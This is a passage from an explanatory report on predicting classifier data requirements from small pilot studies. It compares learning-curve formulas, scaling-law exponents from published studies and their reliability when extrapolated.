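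On log-log axes, the loss fell slowly at first and then faster, before settling into a nearly straight line. The researchers call the slow part the "pre-power phase". It lasted longer on harder tasks and ended sooner for stronger models. Almost every model had left this phase by the time its loss fell below 2.2, but the researchers cannot explain this threshold.

A power law with a floor cannot fit this pattern, because its slope on log-log axes only ever flattens. Lin and colleagues add a constant k for what the model already knows about the task, which they call the pre-learned data size:

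L(n) = f + b / (k + n^c)

Here L is the loss and f is its floor. With no fine-tuning data the loss is L₀ = f + b/k, the pretrained model's own result. While n^c is small compared with k, new examples add little to what the model already has, so the curve is nearly flat. The formula differs from the S-curve above only in where the constant sits. It also has a log-log turning point, which simplifies to

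n^c = k √(L₀/f)

The learning curve of a model that starts far above its floor therefore takes longer to turn. The rectified law missed the measured losses by an average of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, and the older law missed them by 0.036. Both laws have four adjustable numbers. Lin and colleagues tested the fit to the whole curve and did not calculate data requirements.

For prediction from small samples, discarding the slow phase worked better than modelling it. The method starts from the largest training set available and keeps halving it. It fits a log-log line to the results so far and stops when the next, smaller set falls more than five standard deviations from the line. With 1/512 of the data, these lines' predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the models' final results, compared with 0.59 for the rectified law fitted to every point and 0.52 for the older law. The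 method does worse when the whole pilot is in the slow phase, because it then has no straight part to fit.

Later studies give the rectified law some support. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained three Llama models on up to 7.4 million machine-written mathematics problems and measured their error rates on a standard mathematics test. The rectified law fitted the results but the power law with a floor did not, perhaps because the models already knew some mathematics. For the two larger models, the rectified law also predicted the error at the largest training size, which was just over twice the largest size used in the fit. Qin and colleagues then extended the curve to 4 trillion tokens (word fragments), nearly 900 times the largest amount they tested, but that short check does not support extrapolating so far.

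*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces k with a quantity calculated from the network itself. Its predictions of test loss were closer than the rectified law's for all 14 models on all three datasets, typically by a factor of about four. Its explanation of the slow phase is less convincing. The explanation relies on an upper bound for the loss that contains two falling power laws, one said to dominate early and the other late. But on log-log axes, a sum of falling power laws can only flatten as n grows, because the slower-falling term takes over, so it can't produce a slow phase followed by a faster one.

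Other researchers fit fine-tuning results with laws that have no slow phase. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses an alternative law in which the effects of model size and data multiply. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) finds that accuracy, rather than error, follows a power law that rises with the number of fine-tuning examples. On a semi-log plot, this accuracy curve bends upwards like the first half of an S-curve.

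### Curves that get worse or jump

All these formulas assume that more data helps. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested that assumption on a large database of learning curves for tabular data. The main analysis covers 72 datasets and about two dozen learning algorithms. Training sizes start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% a step, with 25 repeats at each size.

They call a curve ill-behaved if the error rises significantly between any two training set sizes, or if the curve violates diminishing returns. About 14% of curves were ill-behaved, compared with 8% when they applied the same tests to an older, coarser version of the database. They judge diminishing returns on linear axes, where the S-curve above passes the test, so the 14% doesn't include ordinary slow starts.

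The rate depends heavily on the algorithm. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression. It was much higher for a small neural network (28%), linear discriminant analysis, which draws straight boundaries using the average and spread of each class (38%), and a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel, an S-shaped measure of similarity between examples (58%). Putting all input features on a common scale largely fixed the problem for the neural network but made little difference to most of the other algorithms.

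In 4.4% of curves, the error rose to a peak and then fell again. Linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of input features. A pilot that ends near the peak would make more data look useless and give an enormous or infinite estimate, while one that begins at the peak would capture only the steep recovery and give an estimate that is too low. In 7.1% of curves, the error rose and had not come back down by the largest training size, so a line fitted to the early improvement could predict a target error that the classifier never reaches. The neural network sometimes improved suddenly, and fitting a pilot that stopped before the jump would greatly overestimate the data needed.

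Yan and colleagues fitted the S-curve formula and others to the full curves. The typical squared error was more than ten times larger when the curve did not improve steadily. They measured this error on the points used for the fit, not on extrapolated points.

The 14% is an imperfect guide for planners. Yan and colleagues left each algorithm on its default settings, and tuning might remove some of the irregularities. Their tests could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, but may also miss real cases because the correction for multiple comparisons is strict. A statistically significant worsening can also be too small to affect a decision to buy data.

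### How to tell which way the estimate errs

Where the pilot falls on the S-shaped learning curve explains why some estimates are too high and others too low. In the 2022 simulation by Mahmood and colleagues, where most estimates were too low, the pilots reached 50 images per class on CIFAR-100 and about 125 on ImageNet. Most pilots in the study by Jain and colleagues stopped at five images per class.

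Examples per class are only a rough guide, because five images per class can fall on different parts of the curve depending on the subject and the network. Jain and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds and everyday objects. Their power law underestimated the data needed for pets, dogs and common objects, and greatly overestimated it for aircraft and car models. On the familiar subjects, the networks had probably passed the slow start before the pilot ended. On the bird photographs, a vision transformer reached the straight part of its curve with less data than an 18-layer ResNet. Nechaev and colleagues found that the slope of a chest X-ray curve at about 50 examples correlated strongly with its eventual plateau, so a small pilot can be informative once the slow start is over.

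A planner can look for the turning points directly, by calculating the gain in accuracy from each doubling and the share of the error that remains after it:

| Gain per doubling | Share of error left | Semi-log estimate | Log-log estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Falling | Usually too high | Too high |
| Shrinking | Falling | Too low | Usually too high |
| Shrinking | Rising | Too low | Too low |

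In the middle row, the true requirement usually falls between the two estimates, as it did for the pilot of 400 to 6,400 examples, but both can be too low for targets close to the ceiling. The pilot of 100 to 1,600 examples falls between the top two rows, because its gains grew at first and then levelled off, and its semi-log estimate was already too low. The worked example in the earlier sections belongs in the bottom row.

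A slow start is easier to detect than a floor. In the 20-class example, the gains grow from 2.5 to 9.8 points within the smallest pilot, which would be clear with a test set of 1,000. The later change in the share of error left, from 76.7% to 78.2%, would be too small to distinguish from noise.

A second check is to fit the line without the largest pilot size and compare its prediction with the accuracy measured at that size. If the measured accuracy is higher, the curve is still getting steeper on the log scale. For the pilot of 25 to 400 examples, the semi-log line through the first four sizes predicts 24.9% at 400, and the measured accuracy is 31.4%. In the earlier worked example, the same check gave a prediction 2.7 points too high.

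Accuracy can also show that a classifier has passed the semi-log turning point. Under the S-curve formula, the distance left to the ceiling at that point is (c/(1 + c))^c of the starting distance, where c is the exponent. By then the classifier has covered 21% of the way from guessing to the ceiling if c = 0.1, 42% if c = 0.5 and 50% if c = 1. With 20 classes, halfway from guessing to a perfect score is 52.5%, so a classifier above that level has passed the turning point whatever its ceiling, provided c is no larger than 1. There is no similar accuracy threshold for the log-log turning point, because that point depends on the floor.

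None of these checks can reveal a peak or a jump in the learning curve beyond the pilot size. A planner using linear discriminant analysis can at least compare the pilot size with the number of input features, and distrust the fitted line if the two are close.

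## How do the fits compare with published scaling laws?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computation used to train it. When the variable is the amount of data, the formula describes a learning curve. Some research groups have measured such curves over ten or more doublings of the data, so a planner whose pilot covers only four might hope to use their results to estimate the curve beyond the pilot's range.

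*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of a scaling law as a power law with a floor, which is a constant plus a falling power law. It treats this formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem because slopes differ between experiments. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the formula and its coefficients may depend on the type of network and the range of sizes.

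A planner can compare a pilot fit with a published law by functional form, exponent, floor and range of n. The exponent c is the easiest to carry over, because counting images in thousands instead of individually changes the coefficient b but not c. But two exponents are comparable only if both formulas have a floor or neither does. Each exponent also describes only the part of the curve it was fitted to.

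### Exponents from five studies

Many of these studies measure loss instead of error. Loss is the average of -ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model has a loss of zero.

The experiments in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* took about 50 years of graphics-processor time. At each training size, Hestness and colleagues searched for the best network size, and they fitted straight log-log lines to the best results. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also left out the floor. For large language models limited only by their data, they give the loss as

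L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor and a term for the number of parameters, N:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 N^(-0.34) + 410.7 D^(-0.28)

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained 42 to 49 combinations of dataset size and network size on each of six image collections and three text collections. Their formula also covers the slow start:

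x = n^(-c) + u m^(-d) + v

E = E₀ x / √(x² + w²)

Here m is the network size, E₀ is the error of guessing, and c, d, u, v and w are fitted. With little data, x is much larger than w, and the error stays close to E₀. Once x is well below w, the error is roughly E₀ x / w, which is a power law with a floor.

Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, trained six classifiers on up to 1.2 million simulated jets. A jet is a spray of particles from a particle collision, and the task was to tell jets that began with a top quark from more ordinary ones. They fitted power laws without a floor to the loss, then refitted the curves for two of the classifiers, both neural networks, with a floor.

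The last column of the table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the reducible part of the error or loss. If a fit has no floor, all of the error or loss is reducible.

| Study and task | Measure | Floor in formula | Exponent | Data to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, predicting words | Loss | No | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, predicting characters | Loss | No | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
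| Hestness and colleagues, translation | Error | No | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, speech | Error | No | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, ImageNet | Error | No | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, text | Loss | No | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | Loss | Yes | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, ImageNet | Error | Yes | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
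| Rosenfeld and colleagues, five smaller image collections | Error | Yes | 0.40 to 1.10 | 5.7 to 1.9 times |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, three text collections | Loss | Yes | 0.74 to 1.01 | 2.6 to 2.0 times |
| Batson and Kahn, six jet classifiers | Loss | No | 0.037 to 0.105 | 140 million to 740 times |
| Batson and Kahn, two of the six refitted | Loss | Yes | 0.19 and 0.31 | 38 and 9 times |

### Much of the spread comes from the floor

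The exponents in the table range from 0.037 to 0.309 for formulas without a floor and from 0.19 to 1.10 for formulas with one. A straight line fitted on log-log axes estimates the slope c (1 - f/E), which is smaller than the exponent c whenever the floor f is above zero. In the running example, the straight-line fit gave an exponent of 0.275 when the true value was 0.35.

The two ImageNet exponents, 0.309 and 0.75, describe nearly the same curve despite their different values. For ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues found c = 0.75, d = 0.61, u = 0.76, v = 3.63 and w = 18.5. These values give realistic errors if n and m are fractions of the full dataset and the full-size network. For the full-size network, the formula gives an error of 69% with 1/32 of the images and 31% with half of them. A straight log-log line through those two points has an exponent of 0.29, close to the 0.309 that Hestness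 and colleagues measured. The curve's slope peaks at 0.33 at around 1/16 of the dataset and falls to 0.13 at the full dataset, where most of the remaining error is floor.

The two laws for text can also be reconciled this way. At 3 billion tokens, with a network so large that its size no longer matters, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of 2.60, of which 1.69 is the floor. Its log-log slope there is 0.28 × (1 - 1.69/2.60), or about 0.10, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The match is only rough, since the two teams trained on different text with different settings.

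For the jets, adding a floor reverses the order of the exponents. One of the neural networks receives 313 measures of how energy flows through a jet, and the other receives a description of how the energy would have to move to match a reference jet. The energy-flow network has the smaller exponent without a floor (0.064 against 0.101) but the larger one with a floor (0.31 against 0.19). Its floor is also higher, at a loss of 0.19 against 0.13. Batson and Kahn also tried a floor on the other four classifiers, but for three of them the uncertainty in the floor was about as large as the floor.

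### What a small exponent costs

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, where c is the scaling exponent. That is 4 times as much for an exponent of 0.5, about 7 for 0.35, 32 for 0.2 and about 1,500 for 0.095. A team that assumed an exponent of 0.35 but got 0.2 would need more than four times as much data as it had planned.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the floor-free exponents to solve the planner's problem for whole fields of research. They chose a target for each field and calculated how much larger the datasets would have to become:

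| Task | Best result at the time | Target | Exponent | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 0.066 | 100 times |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 0.092 | 971 times |
| Translation | 28% error | 12% | 0.128 | 750 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% error | 4% | 0.291 | 33 times |
| Image classification | 19.4% error | 5% | 0.309 | 81 times |

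Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms and in bits when it is computed with base-2 logarithms. Each growth factor should equal (current result / target)^(1/c). For images, (19.4 / 5)^(1/0.309) is about 80, which agrees with the table. For speech, the exponent gives a factor of about 20, not the 33 reported.

These log-log estimates are probably too low, especially for words and characters, where Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos chose targets close to the estimated lower limit for English text. If the lower limit for predicting words is 2.3 nats and the slope of 0.066 is correct at the current loss of 3.37, the exponent of the reducible loss is 0.066 / (1 - 2.3/3.37), or about 0.21. To reach the target, the reducible loss has to fall from 1.07 to 0.18, which takes about 5,300 times the data instead of 100.

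The image target is even harder to defend if the fit by Rosenfeld and colleagues is right. Their coefficients imply an error floor just under 20%, so no amount of data would bring their networks to 5%. But that floor applies to one network design, varied in width and trained with fixed settings, and a better design could have a lower one. The other published law agrees closely with theirs over the measured range, yet it implies that 81 times the data would be enough to reach the target.

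### Why a pilot may have a different exponent

The choice of measure can change the exponent for the same networks and images. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.309 for ordinary error, 0.35 for loss, and 0.488 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Halving ordinary error therefore takes about 9 times as much data, compared with about 4 times for top-5 error. A planner with an accuracy target should look for an exponent measured on error.

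Published laws also often apply to networks that grow with the dataset. On ImageNet, the best network size grew as n^0.573, so the best network for 100 times as much data was about 14 times larger. For a team that keeps the same classifier, the fits for fixed-size translation models, which have exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 and a floor, are a better comparison than the exponent of 0.128 in the table.

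Most of the text exponents describe pretraining, in which a network learns from scratch on a large general collection. A team with a small labelled dataset is more likely to fine-tune a network that someone else has pretrained. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, starting from 15 different points in its pretraining. With p as the amount of pretraining and n as the amount of fine-tuning data, the fitted formula is

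L = f + (G + A p^(-a)) n^(-c)

The exponent c ranged from 0.059 for recent mathematics papers to 0.228 for a house cat's genome, with 0.126 for a statistics textbook. The same model's exponent varied almost fourfold between datasets, so a planner can't assume that one fine-tuning task will scale like another. Barnett calls the study limited, and the formula leaves out the slow early phase that Lin and colleagues found.

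In Barnett's formula, more pretraining reduces the coefficient in front of n^(-c) but doesn't change the exponent. When c is small, reducing the coefficient can substitute for a lot of data. For example, when c is 0.126, halving the coefficient lowers the loss as much as collecting about 245 times as many examples. The benefit is limited because the coefficient can't fall below G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap.

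Researchers disagree about how far the exponent depends on the classifier. Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of almost exactly 0.066 for two quite different designs of word-predicting network, and concluded that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. The jet classifiers' floor-free exponents, however, differ nearly threefold on the same data, and the classifiers' ranking changes five times as the training set grows. Logistic regression tied with the energy-transport network at 1,000 jets, but by 30,000 it was last and the network was second. A team that uses a small pilot to pick its classifier could therefore pick the wrong one for the full dataset.

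### Rare cases and the size of the exponent

Classical theory usually predicts exponents of 1/2 or 1, but *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) notes that measured exponents are usually below 1/2. One explanation is that a classifier continues to receive cases too rare to have appeared in its training set. Novikov works out what this implies for the learning curve.

Imagine a spam filter that recognises a spam campaign once it has seen one message from it, and otherwise gets it wrong. If campaign k sends a share p_k of all messages, the chance that none of its messages is among n training messages is (1 - p_k)^n. The expected error is therefore

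E(n) = Σ p_k (1 - p_k)^n

If there are K equally common campaigns, the error falls roughly as e^(-n/K), which is much faster than a power law. Now suppose that a few campaigns are common and many are rare, with p_k proportional to k^(-(1+β)), where k = 1 is the most common. After n messages, the filter has probably seen the campaigns whose share is above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+β)). The combined share of all the rarer ones is proportional to that number raised to the power -β. The error therefore falls as a power law with exponent

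c = β / (1 + β)

With β = 1, the exponent is 0.5, and the error is about 7% after 100 messages and 3.5% after 400. With β = 0.1, rare campaigns make up far more of the total, and the exponent is only 0.09, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues found for text. A team whose data contains more rare cases than a published dataset should therefore expect a smaller exponent.

Novikov points out that researchers studying neural networks had independently found the same formula. The model is deliberately simple, and its filter cannot apply what it learned from one campaign to a similar one. The model's exponent also depends mainly on the data, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the six jet classifiers.

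*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. Uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, with exponent 0.325 for the WikiText collection, and the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, with exponent 0.88. The predicted data exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. This falls between the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found without a floor and the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with one. No comparable calculation exists for data such as a hospital's chest X-rays, so a planner still has to estimate the exponent from a learning curve.

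### How reliable are the published fits?

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which give a fitted law. Only 28 describe how the researchers fitted the curve, 19 share the analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or saved models. The reported number of data points per fit ranges from 4 to several hundred and is usually below 50. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

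Missing details can change the conclusions. Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5 times as much data for a network ten times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about ten times as much. Later work traced most of the difference to training settings and to which parameters each team counted. Another group could not reproduce the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published, so the coefficients 1.69 and 0.28 are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

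Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their formula by extrapolation. They fitted it to results from networks up to 1/16 of the full size, trained on up to 1/8 of the ImageNet images, then predicted the errors for larger combinations of network and dataset. The predictions differed from the true error by an average of 4.5% of its value, so a true error of 30% might be predicted as 31.4%. Near the full dataset, where the log-log slope is only 0.13, a discrepancy of that size would change the estimated data requirement by about a third.

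Even this accuracy depended on far more evidence than most pilots provide. The fit used about 20 trained networks, and the smallest training sets had around 20,000 images. Predictions were poor for textures, aircraft and human actions when the fitted networks' accuracy was still close to chance. The fits for those three collections and for CIFAR-10 also gave floors of almost zero, which is hard to believe for hand-labelled photographs.

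### From loss to accuracy

Planners usually have a target for accuracy, but a smooth scaling law for loss doesn't predict accuracy directly. Language-model researchers often predict loss or some general measure of capability first, then convert it into a benchmark score. Villalobos concludes that the conversion works reasonably well when the pretraining and final tasks are similar, but poorly when they differ substantially.

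Recent forecasts usually make the conversion with an S-curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six methods. Some fit an S-curve directly to release date or computation, while others first predict a general capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability and flattens at both ends. It notes that mistakes in a benchmark could hold scores below 100%, which would create an error floor. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of computation and found a fairly smooth relationship between scale and overall performance, consistent with an S-curve. These studies support the general shape, but none measures how many labelled examples a classifier needs.

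Lukas Finnveden also had to choose between a straight line and an S-curve in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The post plotted benchmark scores from eight sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model, against loss on a logarithmic axis, and the points looked fairly straight. Finnveden expected straight lines to reach scores above 90% too soon, and preferred S-curves as a central guess, though they seemed more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. In 2022, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared the S-curves with results from PaLM, a much larger model. PaLM's average score was on the trend, with some benchmarks above it and others below. Finnveden thought PaLM was really somewhat below the trend, because better training methods should have given it an advantage. In 2023, GPT-4's average score on four benchmarks was also on the trend. The S-curves therefore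 predicted average scores reasonably well, although Finnveden had to guess the maximum score for each benchmark to set their ceilings.

### What a planner can borrow

A published law can show that a fitted exponent is implausible. The log-log exponent of 0.275 in the running example is close to the floor-free values for speech and ImageNet, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt it. The exponent of 0.038 for the German credit data, from a fit with a floor, is far below the with-floor exponents for classifiers in the table, probably because the fit failed to distinguish a slow decline from a high floor. An exponent well above 1 is also suspect. The 1.10 in the table comes from the aircraft photographs, one of the collections on which extrapolation from small datasets failed.

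However, the team cannot determine the floor just by checking that the exponent is plausible. In the running example, floors from 0% to 10% fitted the pilot almost equally well, and their exponents, from 0.275 to 0.478, are all plausible by published standards. The team also cannot copy the floor from another study, because the two neural networks had different floors even on the same jets.

If the team knew its exponent precisely, it could determine the floor from the pilot. But even if it knew only that the exponent was between 0.30 and 0.40, the slope of the pilot curve would put the floor between about 2% and 7%, and the data requirement between 10,500 and 35,000 examples. Published exponents for similar tasks vary by much more than 0.1.

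## Which curve shapes extrapolate better?

Published exponents do not settle how much data a classifier needs, so a team might look for a better formula for the learning curve. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen. The formula that fits the pilot results most closely is often worse than others at predicting performance with larger training sets.

The curve that best fits the existing measurements may not extrapolate best, as Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) show in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They pretrained an image network on a large Google collection and measured its error on ImageNet, with ten labelled examples per class, as the network processed more images. Up to 500 million images, power laws with an error floor fit the measurements almost equally well with any exponent from 0.24 to 0.40. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but the curve with an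 exponent of 0.40 was more accurate between one and two billion images. Halving the error above the floor takes about 18 times as much data if the exponent is 0.24 and about 6 times as much if it is 0.40.

### What an extra parameter costs

A formula's parameters are the numbers that the fit adjusts. A formula with few parameters can produce only a narrow range of shapes, and if none of them matches the true curve, more precise measurements will not correct the forecast. Each extra parameter lets the formula match the true curve more closely, but it also makes the forecast more sensitive to random errors in the pilot.

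The table shows the size of both effects in the worked example, assuming each of the five pilot accuracies has an independent random error of one percentage point. It gives the errors in the accuracy predicted at 16,600 examples, where the true accuracy is 90%. The random errors are first-order approximations, calculated with no limits on the parameter values.

| Formula | Parameters | Error from the wrong shape | Random error | Combined |
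|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-log line | 2 | +10.4 points | 1.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Log-log line | 2 | +1.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| The same, with the constant m for a slow start | 4 | 0 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |

The log-log line usually gives a closer estimate than the power law with a floor, even though the latter is the true formula here. The power law with a floor becomes more accurate once the random error at each size drops below about 0.4 points, which takes roughly 10,000 test examples. The log-log line's errors are mostly underestimates of the data needed, while the power law with a floor can give estimates that are far too low or far too high.

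### The main candidates

Each formula in the next table gives the error E at n training examples. E₀ is the error from guessing, f is the floor, k is a training set size and c is an exponent. The last row is the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues adapted from a formula common in astrophysics (*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, 2022).

| Shape | Formula | Parameters | S-shape on semi-log axes | S-shape on linear axes |
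|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | E = f + b n^(-c) | 3 | No | No |
| Exponential | E = f + b e^(-n/k) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Morgan-Mercer-Flodin (MMF) | E = f + (E₀ - f) / (1 + (n/k)^c) | 4 | Yes | If c is above 1 |
| Weibull | E = f + (E₀ - f) e^(-(n/k)^c) | 4 | Yes | If c is above 1 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | (E - f) / (E₀ - E)^α = b n^(-c) | 4, with E₀ fixed | If α is above 0 | For some values |
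| Broken law | E = f + b n^(-c₀) × one factor per break | 3, plus 3 per break | Possible | Possible |

The first five level off at f. The broken law does too, provided its last segment falls.

An exponential curve approaches its floor quickly because the reducible error halves each time a fixed number of examples is added. The Weibull curve stretches or compresses this decline. An MMF curve is halfway between the error rate of guessing and its floor at n = k, and it behaves like a power law at much larger sizes. The MMF curve is the same as the rectified law that Lin and colleagues fitted to language models, written in a different form.

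The form that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues propose becomes the power law with a floor when α is 0 and MMF when α is 1. They designed it for curves that start near the error rate of random guessing, improve quickly and only later follow a power law. In a simulation with a known floor, the ordinary power law extrapolated accurately only when they discarded all the points from before the final power-law stage. Their own form extrapolated accurately with those points included.

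The broken law joins several power laws smoothly. Each break multiplies the reducible error by

(1 + (n/d)^(1/s))^(-hs)

Here d is the size at which the break occurs, h is the change in exponent and s is the smoothness of the break. Well below d, the factor is almost 1. Well above d, the factor scales as n^(-h), so the exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + h. If h is negative enough, the error rises after the break, which none of the other formulas allows. With one break the law has six parameters, so the five pilot sizes in the worked example are too few to determine them.

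Viering and Loog describe a nearest-neighbour classifier for two equally common classes that lie far apart. It makes a mistake only if all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its error is 2^(-n), an exponential curve. Novikov adds that exponential curves need strong conditions, such as a clear gap between the classes or active selection of the examples. A team that collects examples at random for a task with overlapping classes meets neither condition.

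The wrong curve shape can make a reachable target look unreachable. An exponential fitted to the worked example levels off just above 83%, below the 83.7% that the team has already measured. With E₀ fixed at 50%, a Weibull curve levels off between 84% and 85%. An MMF curve levels off at about 87%, although it stays within half a point of every pilot accuracy. All three curves put the 90% target out of reach, but 16,600 examples would reach it.

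### Formulas with and without a floor

The comparisons in this section and the next date from before 2025, and many of the classifiers are much older. The comparisons are useful as history and as tests of the formulas, but we can infer little about current pretrained models from their coefficients.

Viering and Loog found that studies often favoured the power law with a floor. Gu and colleagues compared it with MMF, Weibull and other curves for decision trees and logistic regression, and it extrapolated best overall. Kolachina and colleagues preferred it for machine translation across 30 settings. The evidence for other shapes is more limited. Cohn and Tesauro trained neural networks on four artificial problems and found exponential curves for the two with yes-or-no inputs and power laws for the two with continuous inputs. Brumen and colleagues fitted curves for the decision-tree program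 C4.5 on 121 datasets. Of the 86 curves that some formula fitted well, the exponential was closest for 64 and the power law with a floor for 13. But they scored each formula on the points used to fit it, so they didn't directly test extrapolation.

Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, ran a test much closer to the planner's problem, predicting the error on a whole collection of labelled documents from a pilot of either half or a tenth of it. They used eight collections, including news stories and product reviews, and trained fastText, a text classifier that trains quickly, on 13 sizes from 1% to 100% of each. They tried 1,079 combinations of settings at each size and repeated everything on eight shuffles.

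On four of the collections they compared a log-log line, a power law with a floor, and a power law with a floor whose exponent is fixed at 0.5. The version with a floor and a free exponent did best when points from larger training sets had more weight. The log-log line sometimes predicted far too low an error, especially when they had tuned the settings only once, on the full pilot. Johnson and colleagues then applied the winning method to the other four collections. These are its typical misses, as a share of the true error:

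| Pilot | Settings tuned once | Settings tuned at each size |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the data | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Half of the data | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Most of the 9.9% comes from one collection, Sogou News, where the miss was 19%. The misses for the other three were 2% to 4%. Even the smallest of these pilots contained 45,000 documents, far more than most teams have when they start planning.

### Three parameters or more

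The broadest test of simple formulas covers 20 learning algorithms on 246 datasets. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) averaged each learning curve over 25 splits of the data, fitted 16 formulas to its first part, and ranked the formulas by squared error at the largest training size. A rank of 1 is best and 8.5 is the middle. The table compares some of the formulas' average ranks with their ranks on the fitted points.

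| Formula | Parameters | On the fitted points | From the first 5% | From the first 20% | From the first 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line from the last point | 1 | 15.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Semi-log line | 2 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| Log-log line | 2 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Exponential | 3 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Power law with a floor and constant m | 4 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
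| MMF | 4 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 4 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

On the fitted points, MMF ranks five places above the power law with a floor. When only the first 5% of the data is available, the gap shrinks to half a place. The four-parameter curves rank better again as the pilot grows, which matches the calculation for the worked example. The power law with the constant m has a slightly better average rank overall, but Mohr and colleagues put MMF first and Weibull second based on pairwise tests. They advise caution because many fits ran into numerical problems. Yan and colleagues later found irregular curves more often than this database had indicated.

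The flat line, which represents no further improvement in accuracy, ranks above the semi-log line at every pilot size. But it is useless for planning because it implies that no amount of extra data will reach a higher target.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four curve shapes for neural networks on 72 image tasks and 20 language tasks. On most tasks, they fitted each shape to the lower half of the range and tested it on the upper half. The shapes were a log-log line, a power law with a floor, the form E = b(1/n + g)^c, and their own four-parameter form. Theirs was the most accurate on more than 70% of the image tasks, but on a group of ten noisier language tasks it only tied with E = b(1/n + g)^c.

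Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on the same benchmark. It had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the share for the form from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fell to 14% and zero. These percentages don't show how much the errors differed, however, and the broken law was sometimes much less accurate than the alternatives. For one network on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, its predictions were typically off by about 19% of the true error, compared with 8% for a log-log line.

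Two features of this benchmark limit its value for planning. Splitting a range in half tests at most about one doubling beyond the fitted points, while the worked example needs 3.4 doublings. In the image tasks, n is the number of images the network processed in pretraining, and the labelled examples for the final task are fixed at 5, 10 or 25 per class. Like the results from Sun and colleagues, these are therefore not the learning curves a planner needs.

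### Comparisons since 2025

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) retested these formulas on the same tasks and several newer sets of curves. They measured the typical difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true values, so an error of 0.04 means the prediction is off by about 4%.

| Set of curves | Log-log line | Power law with a floor | Alabdulmohsin form | Broken law | Trained network |
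|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image tasks | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 language tasks | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 curves from large language models | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
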